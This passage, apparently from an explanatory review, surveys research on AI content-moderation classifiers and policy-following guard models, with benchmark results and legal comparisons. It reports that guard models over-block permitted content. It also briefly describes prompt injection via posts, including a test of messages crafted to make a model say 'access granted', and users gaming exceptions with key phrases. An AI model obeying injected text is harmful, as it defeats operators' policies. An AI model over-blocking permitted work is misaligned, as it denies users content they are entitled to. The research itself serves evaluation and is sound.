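| NudeNet | 65.3% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
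| OpenNSFW2 | 52.1% | 64.2% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 78.5% | 92.6% | 72.2% |
| CLIP | 84.7% | 97.9% | 82.8% |

The three filters wrongly flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of the censored works. Private Detector flagged the fewest but also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it mainly flagged less nudity overall. On the WikiArt images, NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes significantly more often than male ones. Style also seemed to matter, as all three filters flagged 11 of the 53 works by the painter Zinaida Serebriakova but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani.

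Riccio and colleagues then fine-tuned the filters by training them further, with WikiArt nudes as safe examples and the Reddit images as unsafe ones. All three filters then classified more than 95% of images correctly when tested on images from those two sources that were not used in training. They each accepted about 60% of the censored works. That share hardly changed for NudeNet and rose from 52% to 58% for OpenNSFW2, but it fell from 79% to 58% for Private Detector.

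The researchers concluded that visual information alone might not be enough to tell these works from pornography. But CLIP also classified each work from the image alone, without a caption, title or artist's name. The phrases it used described the two categories and were the same for every picture. Its better result on the censored works suggests that the images contained useful information that the fine-tuned filters had not learned to detect.

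The mismatch between the two art collections is a more likely explanation. Almost half of the WikiArt nudes date from 1900 to 1950, while two-thirds of the censored works are photographs or photorealistic drawings by contemporary artists. A filter could do well on the training images by learning that paintings are safe and photographs are not, and it would then reject art photography. The fall in Private Detector's acceptance rate fits this explanation. Fine-tuning the filters on contemporary photographs could test it.

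CLIP's advantage is also smaller than its 84.7% suggests, because it caught less pornography than NudeNet or OpenNSFW2. Averaging the share of censored art accepted and the share of pornography caught gives 84% for CLIP, 81% for NudeNet, 75% for Private Detector and 73% for OpenNSFW2. The pornographic images that CLIP missed mostly showed women in refined poses and lighting, and none showed intercourse. CLIP seems to have learned to recognize what art tends to look like, rather than why someone made a picture.

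The researchers labelled every image from the artists as safe and every image from the pornographic forums as unsafe, so the labels recorded where each image came from. Nobody had judged whether any of the images had serious value. Labelling by source is reasonable for clear cases, but some artists deliberately work near the border between art and pornography. A platform that bans photographic nudity regardless of merit would also consider some of these removals correct. The four systems are now old, and current vision-language models can take an artist's statement or a platform's rule as input along with the image.

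### Labels that follow the law

Annotators can also label posts by applying a legal test. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2022) turns a 2008 EU law into a series of yes-or-no questions. The law requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against people defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Annotators decide whether a post refers to a group or one of its members, whether the law protects that group, and whether the post incites hatred or violence. The law does not protect "refugees" as a group because the word does not specify an origin, so even a vicious post about them would not be punishable under it.

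In an experiment, German prosecutors and laypeople judged 156 posts. Volunteers invented the posts because the prosecutors would have had to investigate any real ones that were punishable. The prosecutors agreed closely with one another. Laypeople who had only the text of the German statute agreed very little, while those who answered the separate questions were more consistent and came closer to the prosecutors' judgments.

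The full dataset gives weaker support for the method. Two laypeople labelled about 1,000 German posts. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.53 on whether a post targeted a group and 0.56 on whether it incited hatred or violence. It fell to 0.33 on whether the post was punishable, because that answer depends on all the conditions and a disagreement about any of them can change it. On incitement to hatred alone, kappa was 0.11. The researchers wrote that people agreed on the facts but disagreed on how to interpret them.

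Zufall and colleagues then compared two ways of training a model. One model learned directly from the label "punishable" and reached an F1 of 0.39. The other learned the separate questions and combined its answers, reaching 0.42, which they call comparable. The dataset contained only 40 punishable posts. Based on the published precision and recall, the first model caught about 11 of these and wrongly flagged about 5 other posts, while the second caught about 17 and wrongly flagged about 25.

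The stronger argument for separate questions is that they make a decision easier to check and adapt. A user could object that the model misidentified the target, or that the law does not protect the group. An engineer could adapt the system to German law, which also covers "sections of the population" that can include refugees, by changing the list of protected groups.

This approach works only if the model answers each question well. It scored 0.83 on detecting groups and 0.72 on incitement to violence, but 0.11 on incitement to hatred, for which it had just 14 positive examples. Only the questions about incitement cover the speaker's intent. A model that answers them badly could treat a journalist who quotes incitement as if he were inciting others himself.

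Labels made for one purpose may be almost useless for another. The dataset included 425 tweets that an earlier project had labelled as abuse or insults, and fewer than 1% of them were punishable. If a platform used a model trained on the earlier labels to identify crimes, nearly all of the model's flags would be wrong.

Legal training does not always produce consistent labels either. In *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), three annotators with backgrounds in law or criminology judged whether 100 hateful tweets were prosecutable in Greece, Italy and the UK. Their agreement (average kappa) was 0.19 for Greek law, 0.42 for Italian law and 0.43 for UK law. All three agreed that a tweet was prosecutable in only 4 cases under Greek law, 9 under Italian law and 8 under UK law.

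The three annotators disagreed, for example, about the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two saw no clear racial motive in the words. The third considered its timing, the political climate and the reference to the wall on the Mexican border, and judged it prosecutable. The instructions did not make clear whether to use such background knowledge, so the annotators were in effect answering different questions. Courts face such disagreements too, but they have procedures for resolving them.

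Korre and colleagues labelled each tweet from 0 to 3 according to how many annotators would prosecute it, so the labels preserve disagreement. They measured a model's error as its average distance from the label. Always answering 0 would give an error of 0.76 for Greece and Italy and 0.68 for the UK. To predict each tweet's label, they trained small models on the other 99 tweets. The best of these models had errors of 0.54 for Greece, 0.44 for Italy and 0.48 for the UK, so they had learned something useful from only 99 examples.

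Two large language models, Qwen2 and Llama 3, did worse. Without examples, their errors ranged from 1.26 to 1.84, much worse than always answering 0. Putting the other 99 labelled tweets in the prompt reduced Qwen2's error to about 0.7, but a model could do nearly as well using only the fact that most of the tweets were not prosecutable. Adding the text of the law reduced the error in only 16 of 30 comparisons.

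To avoid the cost of expert labels, the researchers also had Qwen2 label 1,000 more tweets and trained the small models on those. Every model's error rose under every country's law. The error of LegalBERT, a model originally trained on legal texts, rose from 0.44 to 1.13 for Italy. The extra labels didn't help because Qwen2 did not apply the test well enough.

### Past decisions or written policy?

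A platform with thousands of past decisions could show some of them to a model instead of explaining its rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Each post combines text with one or more images. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's categories, and a third settled their disagreements.

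The benchmark has four groups of 1,000 posts each. One is a random sample of all Bluesky posts, of which the researchers considered 2.7% unsafe. Another contains posts that Bluesky had moderated, and they considered 84% of those unsafe. The "near-moderated" group contains the unmoderated posts that most resembled moderated ones, of which 35% were unsafe. The last group contains posts from verified organisations, such as news media and universities, and none were unsafe.

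For the policy approach, the researchers gave vision-language models up to about 3,000 words of definitions, principles and detailed rules. For the other approach, they put ten of Bluesky's past decisions for each type of harm, plus ten safe posts, in the prompt without changing the models' weights. This is like showing a new moderator a folder of old cases. The researchers did not test what would happen if a model were trained on all of Bluesky's decisions.

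On the random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored an F1 of 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with examples. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22 because it caught only about 12% of the unsafe posts, though it made no false alarms. Bluesky may have set a high threshold to act only on clear cases.

These scores depend on very few posts. The published recall figures are consistent with about 24 unsafe posts in the random sample. If there were 24, Gemini would have caught 16 with either method, and Bluesky's system would have caught three. Gemini would have raised 13 false alarms with the policy and 14 with the examples, so the whole difference between 0.60 and 0.59 would be one false alarm. Catching 16 of 24 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from roughly 47% to 82%.

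The near-moderated posts provide better evidence because they include about 346 unsafe ones. Gemini scored 0.83 on them with the policy and 0.84 with examples, so the two methods seem about equally good for this model. The moderated posts are little help in comparing the methods, because flagging every one of them would score 0.91, and Gemini scored 0.92 with the policy and 0.93 with examples. All these scores measure agreement with the researchers' reading of Bluesky's policy, and none of the annotators was an expert moderator.

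Examples affected the models differently. On the random posts, Google's open model Gemma 4 flagged more posts with examples than with the written policy. It caught 92% of the unsafe posts, up from 67%, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31. GPT-5.6 showed a similar pattern, while the open Qwen models did worse overall with examples than with the policy.

The choice of examples also mattered. The models usually did best with typical examples of each kind of harm. They did much worse when the researchers chose the past cases most similar to the new post, although this is closer to how a lawyer looks for a precedent. With these examples the models flagged too much, often as "rude".

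A likely reason is that all the similar cases were posts Bluesky had moderated. The safe examples came from verified organisations and did not have to resemble the new post. A lawyer who read only convictions would also struggle to learn what the law permits. To learn an exception from examples, a model probably needs pairs of similar posts in which one fact changed the result, such as the archive's post and the supporter's.

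Examples are also slower and more expensive to use, because the model has to process many additional images for every decision. Gemma ran about 6.5 times slower with examples than with the full policy, and the costs of the commercial models roughly tripled. A platform that trained a model on its past decisions would not have to process examples for each post, but it would have to retrain the model when the policy changed.

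Training on one set of labels can also make it harder for a model to follow another. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 4 to recognise a fixed list of harms. On random Bluesky posts, it scored 0.14 when it applied its own list and 0.24 when the researchers gave it Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, a general model, scored 0.44 with the same policy. The researchers considered all the posts from verified organisations safe, but Llama Guard flagged 15% of them when it applied its own list.

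Like many older datasets, ModerationBench presents each post without the thread around it. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that whether a reply is rude may depend on the conversation. Bluesky's moderators could have read that conversation before deciding, but the examples include only the post and the moderators' decision. If a moderator cleared or condemned a reply because of what came before it, a model trained on that example would have to link the decision to something else in the post itself.

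## Does giving the model the written policy solve the problem?

A written policy can name the fact that decides a case, while a past decision shows only what a moderator did with the post. On ModerationBench, the best model did about equally well when given either one. But the scores count only final verdicts, so they don't show whether the model applied the policy's exceptions or guessed well from the picture.

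### The policy as an input

A conventional classifier computes its score from the content alone:

score = f(content)

Its developers may have had a detailed policy, but the classifier never receives it. A policy-following guard model receives the policy every time it makes a decision:

verdict = f(policy, content)

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that classify posts under a written policy the operator supplies. Each model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. To add an exception for war reporting, the operator edits the policy, and the new version applies to the next post. With a conventional classifier, the operator would have to collect new labels and retrain it.

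OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. When it launches a product, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it after seeing how people use the product. In some launches, this reasoning has taken up to 16% of the total computing power. To reduce that share in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content and runs Safety Reasoner only on that. A platform could treat war footage the same way, using a small classifier to find footage that shows bodies and a reasoning model to interpret the caption.

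OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which models applied several policies at once and got credit only if every answer was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking. The gpt-oss-safeguard models accept only text, so an operator would have to describe the clip of the bombed street in words.

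OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. If a platform copied that reasoning into a statement of reasons to give a user an explanation they could contest, it might cite a rule that does not exist.

Another weakness is that the policy and the post both reach the model as text, so the model might follow instructions contained in the post. OpenAI tested a simple version of this in ordinary chat, with user messages designed to make the model write "access granted" against its instructions. The larger model resisted in about 73% of tests and the smaller one in 51%. OpenAI does not recommend these models for chat, and the figures for moderation could differ.

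Someone also has to write the policy. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (OpenAI, 2026) offers developers ready-made policies, formatted as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. Even with a well-drafted policy, the model still has to decide whether the wording covers a new case, which is the problem Hart described.

### How rules change one another

The rules in a platform's policy often affect each other, so a reviewer who checks them one by one can still get the result wrong. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models can account for these interactions. They collected 186 policy statements on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. They condensed these into 24, then split those into 93 small rules that a reviewer can check separately.

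The 93 rules consist of 37 content rules, about what the picture or text shows; 24 context rules, about things like the audience or setting; and 32 justification rules, about the purpose of a post, such as condemning violence. Lu and colleagues then identified 92 relations between rules.

| Relation | Number | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | 31 | One rule replaces another's usual result | Images of sexual violence break the rules, unless the user shares them to condemn it |
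| Threshold | 24 | One rule makes another stricter or more lenient | An image can stay up with an age limit or a warning |
| Independent | 24 | Both rules matter, but neither affects the other | A ban on assisting illegal activity, and a separate limit on showing drug use |
| Gating | 13 | One rule applies only if another condition holds | A ban covers violent images only when the user celebrates the violence |

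In 30 of the 31 overrides, a justification rule overrides a content rule. YouTube's exceptions for educational and documentary videos have this structure. A model that recognises content well but purpose badly will tend to make its mistakes on exceptions, usually by blocking content that the policy allows.

The benchmark has 2,166 cases, each an image with some text. In 918 of them the evidence settles the result. The other 1,248 are underdetermined, meaning that a missing fact could change the answer. Lu and colleagues set four tasks:

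1. Decide which of the small rules a case satisfies.
2. Read a policy and its list of rules, and work out how the rules are related.
3. Decide whether a case contains enough information for a verdict.
4. Give a verdict on an underdetermined case after learning the audience (general or children) and the purpose (none, medical, educational or public safety).

The first three scores in the table are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each possible answer so that a rare answer counts as much as a common one. The last column shows how often a model judged a case correctly under every context the researchers supplied.

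| | Rules | Relations | Enough information? | Right in every context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8 | 64.8 | 38.6 | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.0 | 37.1 | 59.2 | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 59.8 | 35.2 | 64.5 | 33.2% |
| LLaVAGuard-7B | 55.9 | 4.7 | 48.7 | 13.8% |
| Human experts | 91.2 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 84.2% |

LLaVAGuard-7B, a guard model for images, shows the gap between content and purpose most clearly. It scored 83.7 on content rules, the best of the ten models in the study, but only 35.9 on justification rules. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of the same size, scored 62.4 and 41.7. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly matched LLaVAGuard on content, at 82.8, and scored 67.4 on justification. On identifying overrides, LLaVAGuard scored zero and Claude scored 72.9.

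One would expect this pattern from training a model to spot harm, since such training rewards recognising wounds and weapons but gives little practice with reasons for showing them. The comparison can't prove that the training caused the pattern, because Lu and colleagues compared LLaVAGuard with a general model of equal size rather than with the model its developers started from. LLaVAGuard also dates from 2024.

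### Deciding without the missing fact

A guard model could send the bare clip of the bombed street to a person, but only if it detected that a fact was missing. The large commercial models were poor at this and often treated underdetermined cases as ready for a verdict. Depending on the type of content, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected only 4% to 13% of these cases, GPT-5.4 detected 14% to 34%, and Claude Opus 4.6 detected 33% to 54%.

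InternVL3.5-8B, an open model, made the opposite mistake. It identified at least 88% of underdetermined cases in every category, but it also labelled most of the clear cases as lacking information. For graphic injury, it labelled only 17% of the clear cases as clear. An operator who used it to choose cases for human review would send reviewers nearly everything.

The models' errors were evidently not due to missing policy text, since all the models were given the policy. When Lu and colleagues added the list of small rules and their relations to the prompt, InternVL3.5-8B improved by 5.5 points, the largest gain, but GPT-5.4 got worse by 3.8. Asking the models to think through the conditions first changed little, though Claude's score fell by 4.4 points.

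Supplying the missing fact helped less than one might hope. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave the right verdict under every supplied context in 35.4% of cases, compared with 84.2% for the human experts. Random guessing would get both verdicts right a quarter of the time in a case with two contexts. Graphic injury, the category closest to war footage, was harder. Claude scored highest there at 31%, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 21%.

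Many of the errors came from blocking acceptable content. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right verdict on 94% of the versions that broke the policy but only 40% of those that complied. The small Qwen2.5-VL-3B blocked almost everything, so it got every violating version right but only 2% of the compliant ones. Claude was more balanced, with 71% of violating versions and 63% of compliant ones right. The models had particular trouble with purpose. When the stated purpose was public safety, Claude was right about half the time and InternVL3.5-8B only 7% of the time.

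GPT-5.5 and a Claude 4.6 model gave provisional labels for every case. Experts ruled on the cases where the two models disagreed but audited only a random 300 of those where they agreed, so some labels may favour models from the same families. The human scores also come from a separate sample of 450 cases. Neither limitation comes close to explaining a gap of almost fifty points. The age of the tested models matters more, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger ones since this test.

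### Finding every broken rule

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) tested more recent models with longer policies. Its benchmark contains 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model must name every rule the conversation breaks and no others.

In one conversation, a startup founder asks how to store families' voice recordings without requesting consent each time, and the chatbot mostly helps. The simplest policy has 17 rules, and the conversation breaks six of them. One of them, rule 17, forbids explaining how to collect sensitive voice data automatically without asking users.

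The next policy adds exceptions and conditions, for a total of 30 rules. Rule 18 waives rule 17 if the user says that children are involved and the chatbot acknowledges the risk, but the chatbot must then describe a way to verify parents' consent. It didn't, so the correct answer now includes rule 18 instead of rule 17. If the user cites a tight deadline and asks for sample code, as the founder does, another addition requires the chatbot to warn specifically that using the code without resolving consent could bring legal penalties. The chatbot gave only a general warning, so it now breaks rule 7, which it followed before.

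The hardest policy rewrites everything in terms of an invented regulatory system, with concepts such as "Lapsed Standing" that no model could have seen in training. The table shows the share of cases where a model named exactly the right set.

| | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
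| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This test is much stricter than deciding whether to block, because a guard scores only if it identifies every broken rule and no others. The chatbot's answers to the founder break several rules under every version of the policy, so a guard that detected just one violation would still correctly block the conversation.

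The length of the policy also lowers the scores. If a model judges each of n rules correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, then the chance of a perfect answer is:

P(exact match) = aⁿ

The simplest policies average 16 rules, so GPT-5.5's score of 54% corresponds to getting about 96.2% of individual rules right. The policies with exceptions average 29 rules, so at the same accuracy per rule GPT-5.5 would name the exact set about 33% of the time. It scored 35.3%. Longer policies alone would therefore cause about the same drop as the one between the first two columns. The invented concepts did make individual rules harder. With 33 rules, the same accuracy per rule would give a score of 28%, but GPT-5.5 scored 12.9%.

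For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the same calculation predicts a score of 18% on the policies with exceptions, but the model scored 2%. These predictions are rough because they assume that errors are independent, and real errors are not. Still, the difference between the two models is too large for that to explain. Exceptions caused problems for the guard model that they did not cause for GPT-5.5.

The last row of the table suggests why. It shows the results when Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time, after gathering the parts of the policy that bear on it. The guard's score on the policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, higher than GPT-5.5's score with the full policy. So gpt-oss-safeguard can often apply an exception once someone else has identified the rule it modifies. Identifying that rule is similar to the relations task in RuleSafe-VL, where guard models did worst.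 Asking about rules separately requires many more model calls, and it did not solve the guard's problem with invented concepts.

GPT-5.5 again sometimes confused use with mention, treating a prohibited claim as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or denied it. When applying exceptions, models often relied on one phrase that matched the exception and missed other facts that ruled it out. On a platform that used such a model, users who had learned the right phrase would find it easier to get prohibited content allowed.

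SafePyramid has no human baseline, and a careful auditor might also get one rule in thirty wrong. AI models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the labels. Human experts agreed with the labels in over 90% of the sample they checked. The scores also exclude cases that a model refused to judge, which made up 7.9% of cases for GPT-5.5. Newer models will probably do better, because more reasoning already helped GPT-5.5. On a measure that also gives credit for near matches, raising its reasoning effort from the lowest setting tested to the highest added 14.5 points on the policies with invented concepts and 5.5 on those with exceptions.

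### Following the rule or recalling a habit

A guard model can reach the right verdict without using the policy if the policy forbids what the model was already trained to flag. To test whether a model uses the policy, researchers change the policy and keep the content the same.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke a policy and deleted only the broken rules from that policy. The conversations then complied with the remaining rules, so a model that follows the policy should change its verdict to "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply operators' own rules, changed its verdict only 36% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so 64% of the time, and 82% when it reasoned first.

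When Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy, all three models labeled nearly everything safe. DynaGuard's output therefore did depend on having a policy, but in most cases it kept flagging a conversation that none of the remaining rules prohibited. It seems that a bad-looking conversation and a list of prohibitions were enough for DynaGuard to report a violation. The comparison may make Qwen3-4B without reasoning look better than it is, because its F1 under the full policy was only 27%, and a model that flags little is also likely to label a conversation safe when a rule is removed.

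Reordering the rules should make no difference, but it reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%. Another guard model, GuardReasoner-3B, gave consistent verdicts across different orders only 66% of the time. Li and colleagues designed these tests to motivate their own guard model, which they trained on constantly varying lists of rules. Their model must cite the rule behind each "unsafe" verdict.

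Newer scores for DynaGuard are consistent with this. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on records of AI agents' actions, with policies of up to 100 rules. Some examples keep the agent's actions the same but change a permission or an exception. DynaGuard-8B scored 80% on DynaBench, its developers' own benchmark, and 64% on the new test, where guessing would score about 50%. AdaGuard-4B, trained on examples like those in the new test, scored 89% there and 72% on DynaBench. Each guard did better on the kind of policy it had trained on. DynaGuard's developers designed it for conversations rather than agents, so the unfamiliar content probably explains part of its drop.

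### One image under several policies

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) did something similar with images in *PolicyShiftGuard*. Their benchmark has 2,000 image-policy pairs drawn from 265 images. The policies suit different settings, such as a family service, a medical course or a news site, and nearly every image is acceptable under some policies and prohibited under others. To produce the labels, three vision-language models recorded visible facts about each image, such as whether it showed real weapons or a medical setting, and a program applied each policy to those facts.

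The researchers report accuracy, F1, and a Policy Shift Score, which credits a model only when it correctly handles a change of policy for the same image.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
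| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | not reported |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, although its accuracy is close to chance. It apparently blocked most images under any policy, which produces a respectable F1 but a Policy Shift Score near zero. A benchmark with one fixed policy could make it look like a competent guard. The three commercial models in the table all have successors now.

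PolicyShiftGuard, the researchers' own model, did much better because they trained it on pairs. Each pair combines one image with a policy that blocks it and another that permits it. Part of the training penalty is:

L = max(0, m − [s(unsafe | blocking policy) − s(unsafe | permitting policy)])

The model's score for the answer "unsafe" is s, and m is the gap the researchers want between the two scores. A model that ignores the policy gives the image the same score under both policies, so the penalty is m. The penalty falls to zero only when the blocking policy raises the score by at least m, so recognising a weapon or a naked body does not reduce the penalty by itself.

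PolicyShiftGuard-7B was 86% accurate on policies of the kind it had trained on and 70% accurate on new definitions. The new definitions were not harder in themselves, since people and Gemini 3 Flash both did slightly better on them than on the familiar policies. Gemini overtook PolicyShiftGuard on the new definitions, with 78% accuracy. But PolicyShiftGuard's Policy Shift Score fell only from 74 to 70. It seems to have learned to react when a policy changes, while still misjudging what some new definitions cover.

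In this benchmark, the picture contains every fact needed to apply a policy, and only the policy varies. In the four posts about the bombed street, the policy is fixed and the picture lacks some of the facts needed to apply it. A model could therefore score perfectly on this benchmark and still be unable to tell the archive from the gore account.

### Asking smaller questions

If models struggle to combine rules, an operator can use ordinary software to combine them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *FVH-Bench* on AI-generated images that are dangerous because of what they help people do, such as forged records and diagrams of hazardous procedures. Dedicated image guards caught between 2% and 44% of 500 such images. GPT-5.4, given a general safety policy and a single question, caught 62.6%.

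The researchers then divided the judgement into parts. For each of five ways an image can assist harm, they wrote three conditions and one exception for context that makes the image harmless. The model checked each condition and exception separately against what was visible. The system called an image unsafe only if, for at least one of the five ways, all three conditions held and the exception did not apply. GPT-5.4 now caught 90.8% of the harmful images, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 49.8% to 80.4%. Neither model flagged any of 200 harmless images with either method.

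The procedure resembles Ofcom's three questions, and because it makes separate findings, a user can dispute a specific one. Some of the improvement may have come from the new wording, because the conditions described those five kinds of harm and the general policy did not. There were no false alarms in 200 images, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean many wrongful removals on a service where nearly all images are harmless.

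Software can guarantee that a documentary purpose overrides a ban on showing bodies, but a model still has to decide whether the purpose is documentary. In RuleSafe-VL, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on justification rules, 69.7. The annotators had marked those rules as satisfied only where the post gave explicit evidence of its purpose. For the witness who uploads his film without a caption, the three findings about the violence would be correct, and so would the fourth, that he gave no reason for showing it. The program would combine them correctly, and the documentary exception would not apply.

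## What do courts do with hard cases that classifiers do not?

People who agree on the facts and apply the same standard can still reach different results. The judges at the European Court of Human Rights who heard *Jersild* all knew how the journalist had made his programme, but they split twelve to seven. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the *Miller* test by five votes to four.

A divided court has to reach one result, just as a classifier does, but it also leaves a record of the disagreement and several ways to reopen it. Judges publish their reasons and their dissents, so the next defendant knows which arguments nearly won. A higher court can settle a conflict between lower ones, though some conflicts last. Federal appeals courts gave opposite answers in 2009 and 2010 on whether online obscenity needs a national standard. Courts also narrow a standard case by case, as the Supreme Court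 did in *Jenkins* when it ruled out convictions for films as mild as *Carnal Knowledge*. Legislators who dislike the resulting case law can rewrite the test, as Canada's Parliament did when it replaced "artistic merit" with "legitimate purpose".

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes other methods from American law. Agencies turn vague statutes into detailed regulations. Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide anyone. They also limit each judge's discretion by using canons of interpretation, which are rules of thumb for reading statutes.

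Juries are a partial exception. An American jury normally announces a verdict without reasons, which reduces twelve opinions to one word. But the jurors have heard the same evidence and argued about it, and in an obscenity case appellate judges review the result independently.

### One label from many votes

Classifier developers usually settle disagreement among annotators before training. A comment that three of five annotators call toxic gets the same label as one that all five call toxic, which discards the two dissenting labels. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used a dataset in which annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether a comment was toxic at all. They cite earlier work in which counting the minority's labels lowered a toxicity classifier's ranking score from 0.95, which looks nearly perfect, to 0.73.

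A reader can't recover the dissenting annotators' views from the model's score. A score of 0.6 may reflect uncertainty about what annotators would say, or a prediction that three in five would object. Even in the second case, the reader can't learn from the score who the other two are or why they disagree.

Using language models as annotators can hide more of the disagreement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that models tend to agree with one another more than people do, which risks losing useful disagreement on contested subjects such as hate speech. *AltRA-Test* (2026) presents a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators. In its simulations, a model that copied the larger group of annotators usually passed, but one that faithfully copied the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if it made fewer random errors than the human annotators.

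### Measuring disagreement among reasonable readers

He and colleagues treat disagreement as something to measure. They imagine a set of reasonable interpreters, each of whom relies on the rule's text, has a legal or practical basis for reading it that way, and reasons without contradiction. Each one decides whether a case complies with the rule. The measure of disagreement is the entropy of their answers:

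H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of interpreters who give answer y. Suppose a rule allows footage of dead bodies only for "a serious journalistic purpose", and twelve interpreters apply it to the archive's post about the bombed street. If all twelve agree, the entropy is 0. If nine would allow the post and three would not, the entropy is −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25), or about 0.81. An even split gives 1, the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

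The researchers had five open models judge whether chatbot answers in real conversations complied with 56 rules, adapted from the principles that Anthropic published for its assistant Claude in 2023. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

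He and colleagues then tried two remedies on 5,000 conversations. In the first, which works like a canon of interpretation, they told all five models to read the rule in the same way, for example narrowly, by its words, or broadly, by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, without such an instruction. Many of the twelve strategies helped with some rules, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Permitting fewer strategies can raise the entropy, although the researchers reason that it never can. If the panel of twelve, nine of whom would allow the post, shrinks to three who would allow it and the three who would not, the entropy rises from 0.81 to 1.

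The second remedy resembles amending a statute. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger model judged them as twelve interpreters, each using a different strategy. In one version, the small model wrote ten candidates per round and kept the one that caused the least disagreement among the interpreters. In another, the researchers trained the small model with rewards for agreement and for changing few characters. The table gives the average entropy for the five rewritten rules.

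| What the original rule required of a response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property, reputation and so on | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

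The first rule shows how such a large drop is possible. The original required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the revision only forbids it to "promote or condone" torture. (The paper's list of results gives this order, but a passage in its text reverses it.) A recipe for soup doesn't oppose torture, so a literal reader could say that it breaks the original rule, while a reader who looks to the rule's purpose would say that it complies. Both would say that the recipe complies with the revision. The new torture rule plainly requires less, although most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial shift in meaning in any of the five revisions.

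A rule can also have low entropy without being good. Under the rule "No footage of dead bodies," all twelve interpreters would agree to remove the archive's post. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves consistency without guaranteeing that the result matches what the rule's author intended.

### Is the disagreement worth keeping?

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) object to treating disagreement as noise. They use "ambiguity collapse" to mean that a language model picks one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the ways people would normally argue about it. In 2023, for instance, when a law required an Iowa school district to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", the district asked ChatGPT about its catalogue instead of reviewing each book. The Bible is a borderline case under such a law, but a yes or no from the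 model hides the doubt and the reasons for it.

People and institutions settle ambiguous terms all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons why it is different when a model does so: one model can apply the same reading to a huge number of questions, users tend to take its confident prose as the final answer, and there is usually no identifiable author or procedure for appeal. By contrast, a judge who chooses between readings must justify the choice in public, and lawyers in later cases can challenge it or argue that their case is different. Courts can also leave the larger question open by deciding a dispute on narrow grounds or finding that it has come too early.

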